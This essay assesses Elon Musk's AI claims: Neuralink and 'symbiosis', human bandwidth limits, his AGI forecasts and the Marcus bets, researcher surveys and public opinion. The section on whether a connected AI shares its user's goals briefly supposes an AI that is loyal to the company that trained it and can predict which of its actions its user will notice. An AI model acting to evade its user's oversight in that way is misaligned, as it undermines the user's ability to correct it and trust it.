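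Musk started from the premise that AI will outgrow human control as machines come to hold nearly all of the world's intelligence. He then argued that anyone who carries a phone is already a cyborg of a sort, because a phone remembers pictures perfectly and can answer almost any question. In his view, the connection between people and their phones is too slow, especially from person to phone. People take in images quickly but reply by typing, and they got slower when they moved from ten fingers on a keyboard to two thumbs on a phone. Musk called this connection a "tiny straw" that had to become a "giant river", meaning that it needed more bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second.

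He then described the mind as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and basic drives. The cortex sits above it and does the thinking, but he said it spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. Neuroscientists would call this a considerable simplification. Musk said AI would be a third layer, and with enough bandwidth it would not "de facto separate" from the other two. If billions of people had such a layer, he said, the future would follow "the sum of human will".

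This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his certainty that people will not control AI. He may have meant that they can't control it from outside but could steer it as part of themselves. In that case, his whole argument depends on the third layer staying attached, and bandwidth was the only way he offered to keep it attached.

He also said people would be able to afford an implant because it would raise their earning power so much. At Neuralink's launch the next year, he joked that customers who borrowed to buy one could "repay the loan with superhuman intelligence", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*.

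### The Neuralink launch of July 2019

Neuralink showed its work to the public on July 16, 2019, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco, partly to recruit staff. Musk opened by saying that "even in a benign AI scenario", which he hoped for, "we will be left behind", The Rooster reported. An implant would let people "go for the ride" and give them the option of merging with AI, according to Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers* (2019). Dawn also cited his earlier remark that without such a link, humans would at best be something like house cats.

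Musk treated brain implants as an answer to two different problems, being left behind by a friendly AI and being killed by a hostile one. Implants are a more natural answer to the first, since a person who thinks faster has a better chance of staying useful. Axios reported that he told the audience Neuralink would start by treating serious illnesses, but that its final purpose was to secure "humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI".

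The company first aimed to let paralyzed people control a phone or computer by thought, and Musk hoped to have the device in a human patient before the end of 2020. Its paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), describes the hardware. The larger version had 3,072 electrodes on 96 flexible threads, each 5 to 50 thousandths of a millimeter wide. Threads that thin are too floppy to push into a brain, so a robot hooked each one by a small loop at its end, drove it in with a needle and withdrew the needle. The robot placed threads individually to avoid blood vessels and could insert six a minute. In 19 operations on rats, 87% of the insertions succeeded, and the average speed fell to about one thread a minute when the surgeons adjusted each position by hand.

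Musk described the device on stage as wireless, but the one in the paper sent data through a USB-C cable while the rat walked around. The wireless version was still a plan. The chip could also in principle stimulate the brain through every electrode, but Neuralink had not demonstrated this. The paper states medical aims, such as letting a patient with a spinal cord injury use a mouse and keyboard, and does not mention AI or symbiosis.

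The engineering impressed some specialists, but the larger plan met more skepticism. Scientific American called merging with AI "much more hype than an actual plan". Kenneth Shepard, who studies brain-computer interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios that implants in healthy people were unlikely in the near future. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, weighs a device's benefits against its risks. The benefits may justify the risks of brain surgery for a paralyzed person, but probably not for someone who only wants to type faster. KQED reported that Ryan Stellar, who worked at a company that helps life-science firms with regulation, expected Neuralink to need a trial of 100 to 1,000 people lasting two to seven years.

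Musk made the same case in Shanghai in August 2019, in a debate with Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Ma said AI posed no threat to humanity, and Musk called that "famous last words", according to BSS (2019). He then turned the conversation to Neuralink and to how far computers would surpass people, Wccftech reported.

### Are fingers the bottleneck?

Musk's claim about bandwidth can be tested, because psychologists have been measuring how fast people handle information for most of a century. Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected these measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and concluded that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second.

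They begin with a skilled typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information on average. (After "informatio", the next letter tells the reader almost nothing.) With five characters to a word,

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Speaking is only slightly faster, at 13 bits per second for a presentation at a comfortable pace. Musk could object that the mouth and fingers both move slowly, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In one, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube's arrangement amounts to about 65 bits, and a record holder memorized it in roughly 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second, with hardly any movement. Looking took about as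 long as solving, when it should have been much faster if the hands were the bottleneck.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes a competing implant, puts the limit at less than 50 bits per second, even though he has a commercial reason to prefer a higher figure.

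Even the generous figures leave little room for a giant river of information. Someone who types 40 words a minute on a phone sends about 3.3 bits per second by the same calculation. An implant that raised this to 10 would make them three times as fast, and one that reached 40 would make them twelve times as fast. They would notice the difference, but it is tiny compared with the capacity of the electronics. The smaller of Neuralink's two 2019 devices could record 1,344 channels at once from a rat's brain, 19,300 times a second, with 10 bits in each sample. That is about 260 million bits per second, but it measures the data recorded, not how much the rat could communicate.

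Zheng and Meister call the belief that we think much faster than we can speak "the Musk illusion", and quote his words to Rogan as their example. They argue that a person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second and so feels as if she is thinking them all, though she will think only one. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which is slow enough that he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

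Jiang (2026) makes the best argument for Musk in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper otherwise skeptical of him. Jiang notes that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies to do fixed tasks, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, whose size has yet to be measured. The results from cube competitors make such a stream less likely but still possible, because the competitors also had to hold what they saw in memory and then act on it.

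An implant could also pick up signals that its user never meant to send. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, emotion and the brain's response to errors among the things a better device might read. An AI that detected its user's alarm at a bad plan before she could type a word would be more closely connected to her than any keyboard allows, even if she could express herself no faster. Jiang answers that a signal in the brain is not yet a decision. It may reflect a word she is considering but will reject, or an action she is preparing but will cancel. If the AI waits for her to confirm what she meant, it is again limited by how slowly she chooses, but if it doesn't, it acts on impulses she might have overruled.

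Typing with thumbs does waste time, as Musk said. But he was probably wrong that a faster connection between brain and computer would let people keep pace with a superintelligence, because the person would most likely be the slowest part of the system.

### Would a connected AI share its user's goals?

Even if the bandwidth objection fails and implants turn out to be extremely fast, Musk would still need a reason to think that the AI's goals matched its user's. A faster connection wouldn't make the AI obey. People also direct very complicated things through narrow channels. A ship's captain, for example, can do it with a few words because the crew is willing and understands what the captain means. Ten bits per second might be plenty for directing an AI that shared its user's goals, while a faster link to one that didn't could make matters worse, particularly if it also carried signals into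 the brain.

Musk's best answer is his comparison with the cortex, which is far more intelligent than the limbic system and yet serves it. This is a real counterexample to the idea that the smarter party must end up in charge. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. A company would have trained the AI for the company's own purposes, and the AI could keep running after its user died. To make it as loyal as the cortex, engineers would have to train it to care about the right things, which is the problem symbiosis was supposed to avoid.

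A defender of brain implants could say that close contact would help train the AI, because a person connected to it all day would correct it often and might notice early when its behavior begins to drift. That is plausible if the AI is not much smarter than its user, but less convincing if it can predict which of its actions the user will notice.

Another problem with the third layer is that an AI devoted to keeping the limbic system happy might act more like Instagram than like a source of wisdom. In the same interview, Musk said that social networks succeed by achieving "limbic resonance" with their users, and that Instagram can make people sad by showing them lives that look happier than their own.

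The last premise, that the future would follow the sum of human will, has the same problem on a larger scale. Billions of people want incompatible things, so adding up their desires requires a procedure for settling conflicts, such as an election or a market, and Musk didn't suggest one. He had also told Rogan that people would probably use AI against each other, and they could do that with implants too. Widespread implants would not make people agree, though they might partly address his fear of a dictator by stopping any one person from dominating the rest.

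### What Neuralink had achieved by late 2026

The first human operation came about three years later than Musk had hoped. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Noland Arbaugh received a Neuralink implant in Arizona on January 28, 2024. An accident in 2016 had left him paralyzed from the neck down. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and the robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Before that, he had operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

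By November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies. That month the FDA allowed the company to start LINK, which Neuralink calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence regulators use to decide whether a device can be sold. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. One participant in Neuralink's studies plays the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* by imagining finger taps and hand movements, which software turns into controller commands (Morales, 2026, *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*).

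Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain Record") that one participant has also set a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor. Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which helped its software adjust to daily changes in the signals. Some users now needed ten minutes of recalibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. Neuralink says the record is higher than most people without a disability can manage.

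It would be easy to set this figure beside Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second and conclude that an implant has broken the human speed limit. But the two numbers measure different things. The cursor figure counts how quickly and accurately a person selects targets. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* gives a formula for tasks of this kind, in which the computer picks targets at random from a grid:

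bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (S − 2E) ÷ t,

where N is the number of targets, S the number of selections, E the number of errors and t the time in seconds. The result cannot go below zero. On a grid of 1,025 targets, each correct selection is worth 10 bits, so 68 selections a minute without a mistake would score 11.3. Random targets are unpredictable, so every selection earns full marks, whereas the typist gets only one bit per character because English is so easy to guess. If the typist's ten keystrokes a second counted as random choices among 30 keys, they would score nearly 49 bits per second, although no typist could keep up that speed on random letters.

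For language, Zheng and Meister cite implants from other laboratories that decoded imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits per second and attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate.

The record still supports Musk's plan in one respect, because an implant that matches or beats a healthy hand at moving a cursor removes the hand as an obstacle, at least for that task. But the plan also needs thought to be much faster than the hand, and the implant has not shown that it is.

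Nothing Neuralink has done so far tests symbiosis. Its implants use AI to translate brain signals into commands, but this is narrow AI with no goals that could diverge from the user's. The implants also only carry signals out of the brain, so Arbaugh still reads an AI's answers on a screen. In September 2026, Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page listed active trials for controlling devices and decoding speech, but a trial of artificial vision, which would send signals into the brain, had yet to begin.

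Musk's scheme also requires billions of people to get implants before superintelligence arrives. Neuralink took 34 months to go from one recipient to about 30, roughly one doubling every seven months. Reaching a billion would take another 25 doublings, or more than 14 years at that pace. Unlike all the recipients so far, most of those people would have no serious medical reason for brain surgery.

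## 2020 to 2022: predictions of when AI would surpass humans

Between 2020 and 2022, Musk gave dates for the arrival of superintelligence, which would determine whether brain implants could be ready in time. He also kept calling for regulation and quarreled with AI researchers who thought he was frightening people about the wrong things.

### OpenAI's openness and the quarrel with Facebook

On February 17, 2020, Musk tweeted that OpenAI "should be more open" and that "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." TNW reported that he was responding to a critical article about OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. According to Digital Trends, he wanted both national governments and global organizations to regulate AI. Including Tesla made the demand harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor, though he risked little by doing so because no government was about to act.

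His call for openness is harder to reconcile with his emails. In 2016 he had answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to success. In 2020 he may have wanted OpenAI to be more open only about how it was run, but in December 2022 he tweeted that it "was started as open-source & non-profit. Neither are still true" (quoted in Mollman, 2022, *Elon Musk’s history with OpenAI*). He did not mention that in 2017 he had doubted the nonprofit structure himself and sought most of the equity in a for-profit company.

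Mollman also quotes a 2020 tweet in which Musk said "I have no control & only very limited insight into OpenAI" and that his confidence in its safety was "not high". His limited insight gave him a weak basis for judging the laboratory's safety, but it is also a fair argument for the oversight body he wanted, since other outsiders knew even less.

In May 2020, after CNBC published an article on Musk's strained relations with AI researchers, Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, tweeted that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about" when he discusses AI. In a May 13 tweet reproduced by TNW, Pesenti called AGI a meaningless concept, objected to the claim that it was "gonna be upon us very quickly", and said Musk's talk of machines taking over distracted people from real problems such as fairness. According to Fox News, Musk replied the next day, "Facebook sucks".

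Musk's reply addressed none of these points, although he could have answered some of them. If AGI is a meaningless concept, nobody can say that it is far away. Pesenti had a stronger point if he meant that Musk's version was too vague to test, since the vagueness does make Musk's forecasts hard to score. As for distraction, many AI researchers took the danger seriously. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Nearly half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. Only 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more willing to answer.

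### "Vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years

Musk told Maureen Dowd, in an interview the New York Times published on July 25, 2020, that his work with AI at Tesla made him confident AI was on its way to being "vastly smarter than humans". He put the time frame at "less than five years from now". He added that this didn't mean everything would go "to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird", according to The Irish Times, which reprinted the interview. He also said that very smart people overlook AI because they do not believe a computer can ever be as smart as they are, which he called "hubris and obviously false".

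Musk's remark about hubris repeats his argument from Austin. It may explain why some experts were wrong to say "never", but it is no reason to expect AI to surpass humans within five years rather than fifty. Tesla was also a poor basis for confidence, because its AI was narrow and his own forecasts had failed most visibly in driving.

Musk told Dowd that DeepMind was his "top concern" because it was building an AI that "crushes all humans at all games" (quoted in Lieser, *Elon Musk Warns That AI Could Overtake Humanity in 5 Years*). He compared it to the plot of *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military supercomputer mistakes a teenager's game for a real nuclear war. DeepMind was a reasonable laboratory to watch, and Google's models are still among the strongest. But the chatbots of the following years grew out of language models such as GPT-3, made by OpenAI, whose prospects Musk had largely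 dismissed in 2018. GPT-3 came up in the interview only because it had recently alarmed his partner.

### AGI by 2029 and the bet he did not take

On May 30, 2022, Musk tweeted to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. This forecast was more modest than the one he had given Dowd, because AGI need not be vastly smarter than people and he now allowed seven years for it.

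Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, offered to bet $100,000 against Musk. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus (2022) pointed out that Musk had been saying since 2015 that self-driving cars were about two years away. He also argued that AI trained on large amounts of data does well in common situations and badly in rare ones, so its everyday performance makes the remaining problem look easier than it is. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla using its "summon" feature had hit a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

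Marcus then did what Musk had not done and set out tests. Musk would win if AI passed at least three of these five in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without merely joining existing libraries together.
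- Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

In 2024 he added that a single system had to pass all three, since separate specialists would not be general.

Other people added money until the stake reached $500,000, and the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on a public website. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that he should take the bet if he believed his forecast and otherwise admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch. But Musk had reasons to ignore the offer even if he was sincere, because $500,000 meant almost nothing to him and losing in public would have been embarrassing. Accepting would have forced him to say what he meant by AGI and how confident he was.

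A later bet shows how much a forecaster can reveal this way. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks for AI to perform by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, wins $2,000 for charity if AI can do eight of them and pays $20,000 if it cannot. If p is his probability of winning, he breaks even when

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000,

which gives p ≈ 91%. Musk's "most likely" could mean anything from just over half to near certainty.

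OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three days later Musk tweeted, "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." That month he also complained that nobody regulated AI and said he had been calling for regulation for over a decade, although his best-known warnings began in 2014. Musk, who by then owned Twitter, suspended OpenAI's access to Twitter's data for training until he understood more about the company's governance and revenue plans.

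### What AI researchers expected

Musk's dates can be compared with three surveys in which researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, starting two weeks after Musk's 2029 tweet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered researchers who had published in six venues.

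| Survey | Researchers who responded | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

AI Impacts first gave 2059 for the 2022 survey and later corrected it by a year. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The last column gives the year in which the average probability reaches one half.

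In 2016 the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task more cheaply than humans by 2025, and in 2022 they gave the same chance for 2029. Those years happen to be Musk's two deadlines, so the researchers thought his dates were possible but unlikely. The comparison is somewhat unfair to his 2029 forecast, which was about AGI, because AGI would not have to replace plumbers and nurses.

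It flatters his 2020 forecast, though, because he predicted machines far beyond the human level. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 10%. Multiplying the two figures gives

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or roughly a 1% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025 and vastly better machines within two years after that. This is a crude estimate, since it combines an average with a median, but it shows how far Musk was from the typical researcher.

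The researchers' dates also call for caution, because they depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines could do every *occupation*, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. Both questions describe nearly the same event, so a difference of almost seventy years suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

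They also badly underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. A proof found with AI settled one of these, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026.

### Was the 2020 prediction right?

Musk made three claims to Dowd: that AI was on its way to becoming vastly smarter than humans, that this would take less than five years, and that things would become "unstable or weird" without everything going to hell. The first has no deadline and looks much more plausible than it did in 2020. The third is too vague to be proven wrong, since even the fact that more than a billion people now use AI could be called weird. Only the second can be tested, and its deadline was July 25, 2025.

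AI had become very impressive by that month. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. That was enough for a gold medal, though a handful of teenagers solved all six. In a trial that Anthropic described in June 2025, its Claude model ran a small office shop for about a month and lost money. The research group METR reported in July that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks on their own projects when they could use AI tools. In April, Fortune (2025) had reported that researchers at the top laboratories thought AGI could come within five years, so they did not think they had built it yet.

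As of December 2026, AI has settled the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the second result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). But AI's abilities are still uneven. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

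The verdict on Musk's forecast therefore depends on what "vastly smarter" means:

| Meaning of "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats every human at some task, such as Go | True, but already true in 2020 | True |
| Has knowledge of more subjects than any one person | True | True |
| Matches or beats the best people in a field such as mathematics | False | True of much theorem proving |
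| Far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work | False | False |

The last meaning is the natural one, because Musk was describing a change that would make the world unstable. By that standard he was wrong. If he had meant only mathematics, he would have been off by a little over a year.

His later statements support this reading. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus responded with another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk's new claim was weaker and had a later deadline, so he had in effect given up the 2020 forecast before it expired. In the month of the deadline, he was still describing an AI-run economy as something to come, saying people would one day find it quaint that humans had ever managed the economy (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

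In July 2026 Musk again gave a figure of five years. Gizmodo reported that he expected AI to exceed human intelligence within that time, but the description of the interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), refers to the *sum* of human intelligence, a much higher bar than any one person's. The new forecast therefore makes a larger claim than the old one, as well as setting a date six years later.

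Musk's prediction of 2025 could be wrong and still be more useful than the researchers' estimate of 2061. It will have been closer if high-level machine intelligence arrives before 2043. But the researchers had spread their probabilities over many decades, including a 10% chance by 2025, while Musk gave Dowd one short deadline and expressed confidence in it. Someone who planned around his date would have prepared early, which is a minor mistake if the danger is extinction, but a more serious one if people stop listening after the deadline passes.

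### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Musk's forecast has three years left to come true, and it looks much more plausible than it did when Marcus offered to bet against it. Among Marcus's tests, the evidence of progress is strongest in mathematics. OpenAI had a computer-checkable version of its proof of the local smoothing conjecture the day after finding the proof, although translating one's own proof into that form is easier than translating arbitrary proofs from the literature.

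AI can now handle programs far larger than 10,000 lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes supervising Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. But Claude had a working program to copy, and the test requires writing bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Cooking still looks hard. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, without the heat, knives and clutter of a real kitchen.

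Musk ignored Marcus's bet, but he could plausibly win on its terms if a single system reliably passes any three of the tests, which need not include the cooking test. Marcus was right about self-driving cars and about reliability, but his doubt that AI could get this far while depending so heavily on deep learning (training large neural networks on data) now looks wrong.

### Did the warnings change public opinion?

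The best early evidence on American opinion comes from Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for them in June 2018, three months after Musk's talk in Austin. Of these, 22% expected high-level machine intelligence to be on balance bad for humanity, 12% expected it to be extremely bad, possibly leading to extinction, and only 26% expected a good outcome. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2016, AI researchers had given a date decades later, though Zhang and Dafoe used a definition that was easier to meet.

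The public's predictions were thus closer to Musk's than to the researchers', but this does not show that he persuaded anyone. Zhang and Dafoe polled people only once, so their figures cannot show whether opinion changed after his talk or the documentary. Many respondents had also grown up with films about murderous machines, and people who already feared AI may have paid more attention to Musk.

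In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020), Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to see when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that existential risk became a popular theme after the last quarter of 2014, and that public statements by experts, rather than any actual disaster, had prompted this.

The timing fits Musk's "summoning the demon" speech that October, but it also fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that December that AI could end the human race. All three men attracted attention within months of each other and often appeared in the same articles, so researchers cannot separate their effects by counting posts. Twitter users are also not a random sample of the public, and people who share a warning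 may be mocking it. To isolate Musk's influence, researchers would have to show his warnings to a randomly chosen group, show another group the same warnings under someone else's name, and compare what they believed afterward.
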